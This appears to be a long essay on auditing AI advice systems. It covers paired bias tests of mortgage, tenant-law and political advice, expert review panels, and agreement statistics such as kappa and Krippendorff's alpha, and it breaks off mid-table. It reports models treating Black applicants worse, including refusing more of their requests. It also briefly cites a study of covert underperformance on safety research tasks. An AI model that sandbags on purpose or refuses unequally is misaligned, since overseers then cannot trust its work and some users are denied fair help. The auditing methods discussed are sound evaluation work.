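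### A paired test of mortgage advice

A paired test compares a model's answers to two inputs that differ only in a feature that should not matter. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) made six versions of each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022, describing the applicant as Black or white and giving a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. Everything else stayed the same, including income, debts and loan size. They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each of the 6,000 applications and what interest rate to charge.

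The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often when the applicant was Black. It also suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher on average. Being Black reduced an applicant's chance of approval by about as much as a credit score 120 points lower, and raised the suggested interest rate by about as much as a score 30 points lower.

The gaps were larger for applicants with weaker credit. The table shows the researchers' estimates for an average credit score and for a score one standard deviation below average. The figures for a score one standard deviation above average follow from the same straight-line estimates.

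| Credit score | Gap in approval recommendations | Gap in suggested interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 654 | 13.3 percentage points | 0.47 percentage points |
| 715 | 8.5 percentage points | 0.35 percentage points |
| 776 | 3.7 percentage points | 0.24 percentage points |

On an average loan of $334,000, the gap at a score of 654 would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 in extra interest over 30 years.

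Bowen and colleagues ran the test on eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. All eight suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, and five recommended fewer approvals for them. Claude 3 Opus answered nearly all the requests about white applicants but only 74% of those about Black applicants, so an auditor should compare refusals as well as answers. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and the gaps may be much larger or smaller in current models.

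Banks are unlikely to give a model an applicant's race, but the model may infer it from other details. The researchers removed the race label and gave applicants names that most Americans associate with Black or white people. The approval gap shrank to 1.3 percentage points and the interest rate gap to 0.10 points. In another version, they named either the city with the highest share of Black residents in the state or the one with the lowest. Applicants from the city with the highest share got rates 0.06 percentage points higher, with no clear difference in approvals. The model also treated 70-year-olds slightly worse than 30-year-olds, but the researchers found no clear difference between men and women.

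When Bowen and colleagues told the model to "use no bias" in each decision, the approval gap disappeared and the interest gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. Telling it to obey US fair-lending laws removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest gap. A bank's own instructions could similarly narrow or widen these gaps, so the auditor should test the finished product and retest it whenever the bank changes the instructions.

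### Why the mortgage test needs no repayment data

The two versions of an application describe the same loan to a borrower with the same finances. If race should not affect the decision, both versions have the same right answer, even though nobody knows what it is. Any systematic difference between the AI's answers is therefore unequal treatment.

Comparing the default rates of approved borrowers has two problems, infra-marginality and selective labels. A paired test avoids the first by comparing each applicant with an otherwise identical one, and the second by including applicants no bank would approve.

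The auditor still can't tell from the pairs whether the model charges Black applicants too much or white applicants too little. Even if both versions get the same rate, that rate could be far too high.

Repayment records can help show whether race helped the model to predict risk. In a sample of 1,000 approved loans, Black and white borrowers had similar rates of late payment. Yet when Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo the borrowers' true race, it suggested interest rates 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers, even after the researchers adjusted for credit score, debt and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. This evidence covers only people who got loans, but it gives no support to the idea that the higher rates reflected a real difference in risk.

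An audit that looks only for harm to women and minorities can miss an unexpected gap in their favour. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues changed details in applications for teaching jobs to suggest a candidate's race or gender. The models slightly favoured women and candidates who weren't white. The researchers suspect that developers overcorrected for bias.

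### Paired tests for legal clients

The city's auditor could write 200 realistic tenant questions and send each one twice, changing only the tenant's name from an English-sounding one to a foreign-sounding one. Suppose the assistant gives the same recommendation in 170 pairs, advises only the tenant with the English-sounding name to withhold rent in 22, and advises only the tenant with the foreign-sounding name to do so in 8.

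The auditor shouldn't report all 30 differences as discrimination, because some would appear even between two identical questions. But random differences should favour each group about equally often. If names had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would happen less than 2% of the time. The estimated effect is the difference between 22 and 8, which is 14 in 200, or 7 percentage points.

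Names could still affect the advice even if the split is even. The assistant might favour English-sounding names in questions about repairs and foreign-sounding names in questions about deposits, and the two effects would cancel out. To check for this, the auditor can ask each version of a question several times and analyse each type of question separately.

Legal advice is harder to compare than interest rates, because two answers can recommend the same action and still differ in quality. The auditor could record whether each answer mentions written notice, how confident it sounds, whether it suggests free legal help and how much it explains. Giving a model matched tasks under different framings can also reveal unequal effort, as OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Even when two answers are identical, the model could have processed the requests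 differently, which an audit of outputs alone can't detect.

The auditor can also ask the same question from both sides of a dispute. If a tenant and their landlord each ask whether one damp bedroom breaches the landlord's duties, the assistant should give them different practical advice but the same assessment of the law. If it tells both that they will probably win, it encourages them to go to court when at least one of them should probably settle.

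*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes a legal test in which some changes to a case should affect the decision and others should not. A passenger injured in a car accident has suffered $750,000 in losses such as pain and disfigurement. Kansas limits such damages to $250,000 and Nebraska has no limit, so the court must decide which state's law applies. A Wyoming court applies the law of the state where the accident happened, while a South Dakota court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment took to be the state where the driver and passenger both lived. The experiment also made either the driver or the passenger more sympathetic, for instance by changing their jobs, and this should not affect the decision.

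GPT-5 reached the expected result in all 200 runs, 25 for each of the eight versions of the case. Its answer changed when the location of the court or the accident required it, and didn't depend on which person was more sympathetic. In an earlier experiment, 61 US federal judges decided the same case and reached the expected result 52% of the time. GPT-5's record is much better than the older results on split appeals, but all 200 runs concerned a single dispute, and the experimenters thought the law gave a definite answer to it, whereas judges had disagreed about the appeals.

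### Mirrored political requests

Policy advice needs a similar test for political bias. The auditor could ask the assistant to write the best case for a rent cap, and then the best case against it. If one essay has detailed evidence and the other is a short list of claims with warnings throughout, the assistant is helping one side more.

Anthropic used this method in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025). It gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, and one of its own models graded whether the two replies in each pair were equally helpful. Meta's Llama 4 scored 66% for even-handedness, and the other five scored 89% to 97%, including Anthropic's two models at 94% and 95%. Anthropic also counted refusals and checked whether replies acknowledged opposing views, since a model could treat both sides equally by refusing to help either.

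Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked the public instead, in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*. More than 10,000 Americans judged answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left. These ratings show how the answers came across, which matters to a council that wants residents of every party to trust its assistant. But an answer rated as slanted may still be accurate, because people may see an accurate statement as biased if it helps the other side. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so a city would need to repeat the tests on its own assistant.

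Requests to argue opposite sides of a question don't always call for equally strong essays. If the evidence that rent caps reduce the supply of rental homes is stronger than the evidence that they don't, an honest essay in favour of a cap has to concede more than an honest essay against one. An AI could make the two essays match only by inventing evidence for one side or hiding it for the other. The auditor can ask for equal effort, accuracy and respect, and leave people who know the research to judge how strong the conclusions should be.

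A cleaner test changes only who is asking. The auditor could ask whether the city should adopt a rent cap, once as a councillor from a left-wing party and once as one from a right-wing party. If both councillors say they care equally about current and future tenants, the recommendation should be the same. If the assistant recommends the cap to one and opposes it for the other, it is tailoring its advice to their presumed politics.

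### Deciding what should not matter

Every paired test depends on deciding which features are irrelevant. Race is an easy case for a mortgage, because US law forbids lenders from considering it. Deciding which details about a tenant are irrelevant is often harder.

| Detail | Should it change the housing assistant's advice? |
|---|---|
| The tenant's name | No |
| A child with asthma | Yes, because it makes the damp more serious |
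| Income | Not on whether the landlord broke the law, but a poor tenant may qualify for free legal help |
| Immigration status | Perhaps not on the right to repairs, but it could affect the risks of going to court |
| Neighbourhood | Perhaps, if inspections take longer there, but it can also reveal ethnicity |

It helps to separate the legal conclusion from the practical advice. An auditor can require the assistant to describe the landlord's duties the same way to rich and poor tenants, but allow it to mention free legal help only to the poor ones. Lawyers and tenants' groups should decide which differences to allow before the test.

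The auditor also needs to check that the assistant responds to details that matter. An assistant that told everyone to keep paying would pass every test that changed only names and incomes. In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested legal models with some changes to cases that should alter the answer and others that shouldn't. They found that existing models responded to irrelevant changes and often failed to tell related legal rules apart.

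Experts may disagree about which factors are relevant. In the car accident experiment, only 31% of the judges applied the Kansas limit on damages, compared with an expected 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges may have thought it unjust to limit compensation for someone so badly injured. They add that South Dakota's looser standard may give judges room to act on that view. If so, some of the judges' apparent errors were legitimate uses of discretion, and GPT-5's perfect score partly reflects the experimenters' view of the law.

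Paired tests can also miss unequal results between groups. Suppose the assistant advises tenants not to withhold rent only if their lease is shorter than a year. Changing a tenant's nationality makes no difference to the advice. But if 80% of recent immigrants and 20% of other tenants have short leases, the assistant will discourage four times as large a share of immigrants. That may be reasonable if landlords can easily refuse to renew short leases, and unreasonable if the law protects all tenants equally. To notice the pattern, the auditor has to compare the advice that real groups of tenants receive, in addition to testing pairs of invented tenants.

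### When the advice is consistently wrong

An assistant could tell every tenant that written notice is unnecessary, regardless of the tenant's name or how they word the question. If the law requires written notice, this advice is wrong every time, but it still passes every test that repeats the question, rewords it or changes the name.

In practice, a model's stability can be a poor guide to its accuracy. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) repeated questions about ten contracts three times. Under one set of conditions, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each changed its answers between repeats 4.4% of the time, but their accuracy was 73%, 88% and 87% respectively. These figures are rough because there were only 30 questions, but the equally stable models clearly weren't equally accurate. In the study of split appeals, Claude 3.5 was far more stable than GPT-4o, yet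 both agreed with the court's actual decision only slightly more than half the time.

Making a system more consistent can make it less accurate. Suppose an assistant says seven times in ten that a tenant can withhold rent without notice, and the developer makes it always give its most common answer. The assistant is now perfectly consistent on this question, but if the law requires notice, its error rate has risen from 70% to 100%.

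Consistent errors are at least easier to find. If the assistant's advice about notice varies from one conversation to the next, a lawyer has to read many answers to learn how often it's wrong. If it gives every tenant the same wrong advice, a lawyer can find the mistake by reading one answer, and the developer can correct it for everyone.

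## Having experts judge the advice

An assistant can give every tenant with a damp bedroom the same advice, and that advice can still be poor. When lawyers dispute the answer, the auditor has no agreed answer to compare the advice with, and the best available check is usually the opinion of people who know the subject. But a confident colleague, a long answer or the knowledge that a machine wrote it can sway an expert, so the result depends heavily on how the auditor sets up the panel.

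### Setting up the panel

The experts should come from more than one school of thought. For tenant advice, that means lawyers who act for landlords as well as those who act for tenants. For the rent cap, it means economists and planners known to disagree about rent control. A panel of only tenants' lawyers might approve advice to withhold rent, even if landlords' lawyers would call that advice reckless.

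Someone other than the developer should choose the panel. *There's No Free Benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that people can capture, water down and abuse legal benchmarks, and that designing one means trading off transparency, objectivity, expertise and resources. For example, the best-informed housing lawyers in a city may have worked for its landlords or its council, so an auditor who excludes everyone with an interest may end up with people who know less.

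The questions should be a random sample of what tenants ask, with personal details removed. Questions that experts write for a test tend to be tidier than real ones, which leave out facts, mix several problems and sometimes rest on a mistake about the law.

The panel shouldn't know who wrote each answer. The auditor can put all the answers in the same format and ask for similar lengths. After the experts have judged the answers, the auditor can have them guess which ones came from the AI. If they guess right 80% of the time, these steps didn't hide the source well enough.

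Some of the answers the experts judge should come from people. Otherwise the auditor can't tell whether a 10% rate of poor advice is better or worse than what tenants would get without the assistant. These people should work under realistic conditions, so if tenants would otherwise get 20 minutes with a lawyer at a free clinic, the lawyers in the test should have 20 minutes and their usual reference books.

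Each expert should record a judgement privately before any discussion, and the auditor should keep that record even if the expert later changes their mind. Suppose nine experts split five to four in private, then agree unanimously after a meeting. The four may have heard a good argument, or they may have given way to a senior colleague.

The auditor can test the reviewers by planting a serious mistake in some of the answers, such as a real case cited for the wrong point. If the reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted mistakes, their detection rate is 70%, although with so few answers the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. If the same reviewers find serious mistakes in 7% of the assistant's own answers, the real figure is probably nearer 10%. This assumes that the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as the assistant's own and that the reviewers raise no false alarms. The auditor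 can check for false alarms by including answers known to be sound.

### Law professors and AI answers

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) used several of these safeguards to test short answers about contract law. They recruited 16 professors from 14 US law schools, and all the professors taught from the same casebook. The professors wrote the kind of questions students ask after class, and the researchers selected 40, with ten each on particular cases or statutes, legal doctrine, hypothetical disputes and policy.

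Each professor answered ten questions that someone else had written. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions, and NotebookLM could consult the casebook. The professors then looked at pairs of anonymous answers and chose the one they would rather give to a student. They never judged their own answers and couldn't declare a tie. In total they made 2,918 comparisons, some between answers from the two AI systems.

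The AI answers won 75.33% of their comparisons with the professors' answers. Gemini won 75.92% and NotebookLM 74.75%. Every professor preferred the AI answers overall, choosing them at least 56% of the time. Individual professors' own answers won between about 3% and 51% of their comparisons with the AI answers.

The professors could also flag an answer as poor enough to harm a student's learning. On average, they flagged AI answers 3.53% of the time and each other's answers 12.06% of the time. Individual professors had between 1% and almost 40% of their answers flagged, and the professor with the lowest rate did better than either AI system. A lawyer judging advice that could lead a client to lose their home might use a different threshold from the professors'.

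The AI systems did about as well on policy as on the other categories. Gemini's win rate was lowest on hypothetical disputes, at 74.24%, and highest on cases and statutes, at 77.17%, with policy in between. However, the policy questions were about such things as why contract law disfavours punitive damages. Answering them well means explaining well-known arguments, which is easier than advising a council on whether to cap rents. Across all four categories, the professors who wrote the 40 questions labelled 24 as having a clear answer, only seven as depending on a vague standard and three as lacking a clear rule. The AI systems' lead was similar whatever the label, but the study contains little evidence about contested questions.

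The conditions also suited the AI systems. The researchers asked the professors to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and to do no research, as if a queue of students were waiting. Those limits are realistic for a chat after class, but they make the professors' answers a weak baseline for considered legal advice. Only 16 of the 60 invited professors took part, and professors from the highest-ranked schools were over-represented. The professors judged the answers in August 2025, and an AI judge later ranked some newer models higher.

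Length explains some of the AI systems' success. The researchers had told them to aim for about 90 words, based on sample answers from the professors, but longer answers still tended to win. Answers that were easier to read, or that used more questions and other teaching prompts, tended to lose. The researchers used seven features, including length, structure and confidence of tone, to predict which answer would win. The AI answers won more often than predicted, so Salinas and colleagues infer that part of the lead came from better content. That is plausible, but the features were simple measures of wording and sentence structure, and they may have missed other aspects of style that helped the AI systems, such as a smoother explanation.

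### Does agreement reveal a shared standard?

Salinas and colleagues also argue that the professors must have been applying a shared professional standard, because they agreed more often than a general preference for AI answers would explain. The main calculation behind this argument can't support it. If the professors did apply a shared standard, an auditor could treat agreement among experts as evidence that the advice meets the standards of the profession.

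Suppose K professors judge the same pair of answers and d of them are in the minority. The share of pairs of professors who agree is:

observed agreement = 1 − 2d(K − d) / (K(K − 1))

The researchers compare this with a minimum, which they describe as the agreement to expect if the professors shared a leaning towards AI but otherwise followed private tastes:

minimum agreement = 1 − 2d / K

Subtracting one from the other gives:

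observed − minimum = 2d(d − 1) / (K(K − 1))

This difference can never be negative, and it is positive whenever at least two professors are in the minority. Suppose eight professors ignore the answers and choose at random, each with a three in four chance of picking the AI. If they vote six to two, the observed agreement is 57% and the minimum is 50%, so the difference is positive even though nobody applied any standard.

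A fairer baseline for the observed agreement is the rate that independent votes would produce. If every professor had a 76% chance of choosing Gemini's answer, whatever the two answers said, two professors would agree 0.76² + 0.24² = 63.5% of the time. In fact, they agreed about 65% of the time on doctrine and on hypothetical disputes, 68% on cases and statutes, and 77% on policy. Only the policy figure is well above 63.5%, and it is based on just ten questions.

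The professors therefore probably responded to the same features of the policy answers. They may have rewarded good reasoning, but they may also have favored longer answers or marked down a few obviously weak human ones. The researchers report that a separate analysis of correlations between judges also supports their view, but a shared preference for longer answers could produce such correlations.

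A standard that experts share can still be too narrow. Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”* points out that law also depends on disagreement, and that a model that reliably gives the profession's mainstream view could make legal teaching more uniform. An audit panel of like-minded experts might similarly mark down a sound but unusual argument.

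### Rubrics and comparative judgement

The professors were using comparative judgement, in which experts choose the better of two answers. The main alternative is to score each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written in advance. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers try both methods on 30 tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company, such as drafting counter-arguments to a brief and preparing a checklist for a share purchase.

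To get outputs of known quality, the researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work that was excellent, good or intermediate in six respects: depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. For each task, a lawyer saw one output at each level and either scored all three with a rubric or compared them in pairs. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

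Yang and colleagues then checked whether each method put the three levels in the intended order. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped and −1 if the order is reversed. The average across the 30 tasks was 0.908 for comparative judgement and 0.150 for rubrics. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for a rubric score.

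These correlations are based on the pooled judgements of many lawyers. In individual comparisons, the lawyers chose the higher-level output only 66.9% of the time. That output got the better rubric score 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, and guessing would give 50%. Pooling helps a lot because about 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each of them independently has a 67% chance of choosing the higher level, the majority will choose it about 93% of the time. A majority of three lawyers would choose it only about 75% of the time, so an auditor with a small panel shouldn't expect a correlation near 0.9.

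The rubrics did poorly partly because two outputs got the same score on any one criterion in about three-quarters of cases. For example, a housing rubric might give a point for mentioning written notice. An answer that mentions it in passing would earn the same point as one that explains what to write and when to send it. More demanding criteria might have worked better.

The researchers created the quality levels by prompting, which limits what the results show. An "excellent" output is one they asked the model to make excellent, and it may not be more accurate about the law. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience thought the differences were realistic for junior lawyers' work. But the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, while real advice can be thorough but imprecise.

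The higher-level output was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so someone who always chose the longer output would have picked the higher-level one far more often than the lawyers did. To measure the effect of length, the researchers generated new versions of the lower-level outputs that were longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs. They had preferred the excellent output 70.3% of the time before the change, compared with 43.7% afterwards.

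Assuming that being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, the lawyers would choose the excellent output about 57% of the time if both were the same length. By this estimate, about two-thirds of its original advantage over chance was associated with length. Some of this association may reflect quality, because a longer output can contain more useful analysis and the rewriting may have changed quality as well as length. But many of the lawyers probably skimmed, because they typically spent less than two minutes on a comparison and one output was often several hundred words longer than the other. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts such as favouring the longer output may explain part of the time saved.

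Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice were the least likely to choose the intended output. They chose it 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The groups were small, but the senior lawyers may have cared less about the qualities the prompts added.

Comparisons are good for deciding whether a new version of the assistant is better than the old one. They can't show that either version is good enough, since experts have to pick a winner even if both answers leave out written notice. With a rubric, an auditor can catch that omission and show the developer what to fix. Experts can also consult a rubric while they compare answers. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) used this approach for 1,331 pairs of legal answers and found about 80% agreement between human reviewers in a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs.

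### Keeping disagreement visible

An overall preference can hide a split between experts. Suppose ten tenants' lawyers and ten landlords' lawyers each compare the same number of answers from an updated housing assistant and the old one. The tenants' lawyers prefer the update 90% of the time and the landlords' lawyers 30% of the time. The update may only have moved the advice towards the tenants' side, but the overall figure of 60% makes it look like a modest improvement.

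Guha's *LegalBench2* proposes a benchmark that preserves disagreements between experts. Its premise is that legal work can be better or worse without being right or wrong, and that experts may reasonably disagree about which of two answers is better. Several attorneys compare answers to tasks in areas such as litigation, arbitration and civil legal aid. One aim is to rank AI systems separately for each attorney.

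Separate rankings need more data. To measure one lawyer's preference to within about ten percentage points, an auditor would need roughly 90 to 100 comparisons from that lawyer. A city might settle for separate results for tenants' and landlords' lawyers, which would be enough to reveal the split in the example.

### Delphi, RAND/UCLA and Cooke's method

In the late 1940s and early 1950s, RAND, a US research organisation, developed the Delphi method to combine expert opinions and explore whether experts agree. In a typical Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to dominate.

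Dissenters in a Delphi study may move towards the group because they have learned something or because they are tired of disagreeing, and the final average doesn't show which. An auditor should therefore publish the range of answers and the reasons from every round. A variant called the policy Delphi looks for opposing views. It suits the rent cap example well because it would give the auditor a list of serious arguments on each side that good advice to the council should mention.

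The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method keeps the experts' disagreements in the final result. Researchers developed it in the 1980s to judge when medical procedures are worth doing, because clinical trials often don't cover the kind of patient a doctor is treating. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes the steps. Experts receive a review of the evidence and a list of detailed cases. Working alone, they rate the procedure for each case from 1, if the harms greatly outweigh the benefits, to 9, if the benefits greatly outweigh the harms. They then meet, compare their ratings, discuss the differences and rate each case again privately.

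The moderator doesn't push for consensus, because the meeting is meant to separate real disagreement from disagreement caused by tiredness or misunderstanding. The procedure counts as appropriate if the median rating is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. If the panel disagrees, the result is uncertain whatever the median. *A conceptual framework and protocol for defining clinical decision support objectives* gives the usual definition, under which a panel of eight to ten disagrees if at least three members rate the procedure 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9.

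Suppose nine lawyers rate the advice to withhold part of the rent because of one damp bedroom, and their ratings are 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. The median is 7, but three low ratings and five high ones count as disagreement, so the result is uncertain. In the discussion, the three lawyers who gave low ratings say they assumed the tenant hadn't given notice. Once the description states that the tenant has, they change their ratings to 6, 7 and 7, and the advice counts as appropriate. If they had instead understood the facts and thought the risk of eviction too high, the result should have stayed uncertain, and an assistant that firmly told the tenant to withhold rent would be overconfident.

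This method carries over well to legal advice, with two changes. The medical version leaves out cost, but the legal version should include it because a tenant has to consider legal fees. Also, under the method's rule, two dissenters on a panel of nine are too few to count as disagreement, so a minority view with only two seats could disappear from the result. The auditor should give each main school of thought at least three seats or report dissent separately.

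Roger Cooke's method, also called the classical model, gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, explain that it combines two scores. One measures statistical accuracy. For example, if an expert gives ten ranges and puts a 90% chance on each containing the true figure, about nine should contain it. The other score rewards experts for giving narrow ranges, which are more informative.

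Suppose two experts estimate the chance that the rent cap will reduce the city's supply of rental homes by more than 3,000. One says 80% and the other says 20%. The simple average is 50%. If the first expert did much better on questions about past housing policies and gets a weight of 0.75, the combined estimate is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%. A dissenting expert's weight depends on their record, and an expert with a very poor record may get a weight of zero.

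Evidence supports testing experts this way. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 applications of the method between 2006 and March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Weighting experts by performance generally gave more accurate and informative results than weighting them equally. This advantage tends to be smaller on new questions than on the questions used to set the weights. Hanea and Nane describe the method as fairly demanding.

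Cooke's method works for quantities, so an auditor can use it for policy forecasts of vacancies, rents or the number of homes. It doesn't work for judging whether one damp bedroom is bad enough to justify withholding rent. An auditor could test lawyers on what the statute says, but a lawyer who knows every section may still have poor judgement about a borderline case. Weighting lawyers by how well they predict court rulings would change the question to what a court would do. An auditor also can't use the method to decide whether current tenants matter more than future ones, because there are no known answers to calculate the weights from.

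### What a panel's approval means

The auditor's report should match the question that the panel answered.

| Question for the panel | Possible result | What the auditor can report |
|---|---|---|
| Would you be willing to give this advice? | Eight of nine lawyers say yes | The panel finds the advice professionally acceptable |
| Which of these two answers is better? | The assistant wins 60% of comparisons with clinic lawyers | The panel prefers the assistant to these lawyers, working under these conditions |
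| Could this advice cost the tenant money or a home? | Reviewers flag 4% of answers | Reviewers saw a risk of harm in 4% of answers and may have missed others |

None of these results shows that the advice is correct. Suppose all nine lawyers accept the assistant's advice that a tenant can give written notice by email, and an appeal court later rules that only a signed letter counts. The advice was professionally acceptable when the assistant gave it, but the tenant may still lose the case. The panel also wouldn't have flagged the advice as harmful, because no member saw the danger.

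A panel can show that advice is misleading even when its members can't agree on the right recommendation. If they split evenly over the rent cap and the assistant tells the council that experts overwhelmingly oppose it, the auditor can report that, judging by this panel, the assistant has misrepresented expert opinion. The auditor doesn't have to decide which half is right.

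## Estimating error when experts disagree

Suppose three housing lawyers review 100 of the assistant's answers for advice that could harm a tenant, and they disagree about 20 of them. One lawyer may have misread an answer, the instructions may not have said what counts as harm, or the lawyers may disagree about how much risk a tenant should take. The auditor needs to find out which, so that they can correct misreadings, rewrite unclear instructions, and include real differences of opinion in the audit's results.

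### Slips, unclear questions and principled differences

A slip is a mistake that a reviewer would correct on a second look. To find slips, the auditor can ask the lawyers to judge some answers again a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier marks. If a lawyer calls an answer harmful the first time and harmless the second, one of those judgements was probably a slip, or the lawyer was never sure.

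Reviewers can also disagree because they understood the question differently. In an example from Guerdan and colleagues, raters have to say whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take it as a friendly name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader may know the word as a wartime slur. Telling the raters who is speaking, and where, would probably settle the disagreement. Similarly, the auditor could tell the three housing lawyers whether "harm" includes legal fees, then ask them again.

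Disagreements of principle remain after both steps. One lawyer may still think that nobody should risk eviction over a single damp room, while another may think that landlords seldom make repairs until they lose money.

Written reasons help the auditor tell these cases apart. "I missed the second paragraph" indicates a slip, and "I didn't count legal fees as harm" indicates an unclear question. Reasons can also expose false agreement, as when two lawyers both call an answer harmful but for different faults. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) found a similar problem in AI judges. When they repeated a check, they gave the same verdict more than 99% of the time, but on tasks such as counting words their stated reasons matched as little as 19% of the time.

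*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) combined written reasons with a second rating. Four people read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false or left the matter open. They could choose more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they read all the labels and reasons, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense. They no longer stood by about 11% of their own reasons. In 188 of the 500 pairs, at least one label had lost the support of everyone who chose it.

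Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed the labels that raters had withdrawn, and to 0.69 when they kept only labels that most of the other raters accepted. Some of this rise is automatic, because removing unpopular labels removes disagreement. Even after raters withdrew their own mistakes, the average pair still had 1.5 different labels, so slips explain only part of the variation. The researchers also chose pairs known to cause disagreement, so slips may be less common elsewhere. And the raters had seen each other's reasons before they reconsidered, so colleagues may have persuaded some of them to change their minds. An auditor who wants to count slips should collect the second ratings before sharing anyone's reasons.

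An auditor who can't classify every disagreement can still report a range. Suppose the assistant matches the majority of lawyers on 80 of 100 questions, and the auditor thinks 30 of the 100 have more than one defensible answer. If the auditor doesn't know which 30, all 20 mismatches could be defensible, so the assistant's accuracy is between 80% and 100%. If the auditor identifies the 30 and finds only 15 of the mismatches among them, the other five are errors and the range narrows to between 80% and 95%. Guerdan and colleagues propose ranges of this kind, assuming that the majority is right wherever there is only one defensible answer.

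### Calculating agreement beyond chance

Two lawyers who call most answers acceptable will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose they review 100 answers with these results:

| | Lawyer B: acceptable | Lawyer B: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A: acceptable | 90 | 4 |
| Lawyer A: harmful | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 answers. Each lawyer calls 94% of the answers acceptable, so if they made their choices at random at that rate, they would agree 0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7% of the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

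kappa = (0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29

If the lawyers had instead agreed that 46 answers were acceptable and 46 were harmful, and disagreed on the other eight, with each lawyer calling four of them harmful, they would still have agreed on 92. But chance agreement would have been only 50%, and kappa would have been 0.84.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Shergadwala avoids it by using Gwet's AC1, which assumes that raters agree by chance only when they are uncertain. For the lawyers in the table, chance agreement under AC1 is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 11.3%, which gives a coefficient of 0.91.

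Agreement therefore looks poor by kappa and excellent by AC1. AC1 is high because the lawyers agree on nearly all the answers. The low kappa reflects their disagreement about the harmful ones, since both lawyers flagged only two of the ten that at least one flagged. An auditor looking for dangerous advice should give more weight to that disagreement, and should publish the whole table along with any coefficient.

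Experts can disagree often, even on factual questions. In *Zephyrus-R1*, Yu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked three meteorologists to label 100 claims from weather reports as supported, refuted or neutral by comparing each with another report on the same weather. Each pair of meteorologists gave the same label to 46% to 57% of the claims, with a kappa between 0.21 and 0.31. On only 10% to 14% of the claims did one choose "supported" and the other "refuted". Most disagreements involved the neutral label, so a clearer definition of "neutral" might have removed many of them.

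### Three examiners and 26 AI judges

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) traced a disagreement between experts to a gap in the marking rules. The researchers gave 42 law students and practitioners and eight AI models a mock Thai bar exam with three questions on partnership and company law. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council wrote the questions and model answers, and they didn't know that AI models were taking part. Each examiner marked every participant's answer to one question. The other two then independently marked five participants' answers to that question, so 15 answers received three marks each, out of 10.

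Twenty-six AI judges also marked these 15 answers. They saw what the examiners saw: the question, the official marking rules, the model answer and the candidate's answer.

The examiners' alpha was only 0.36. Alpha compares disagreement about the same answer with the disagreement expected if the marks were shuffled. In the published scores, the squared difference between two examiners' marks for the same answer averages 5.97. For two marks drawn at random from all 45, it averages 9.31. Alpha is therefore 1 − 5.97/9.31 = 0.36. Three of the 15 answers account for 72% of the disagreement.

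The examiners agreed well on the ten answers to two of the questions, with an alpha of 0.75. The three AI judges that the researchers studied most closely had the same alpha on those answers. On the five answers to the remaining question, the examiners' alpha was −0.34, which means they disagreed more than they would have if their marks had been shuffled. The three AI judges still had an alpha of 0.68 on those five answers.

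That question was about when a company is bound by its directors' actions. In three of the answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing section 1023/1, a good-faith exception that is decisive in the model answer. Under the marking rules, a correct conclusion scores 0 to 1 if the reasoning is unusable, 5 to 6 if it is acceptable and 7 to 8 if it is good. The rules don't specify which range applies when a decisive section is missing.

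| | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.4 Nano |
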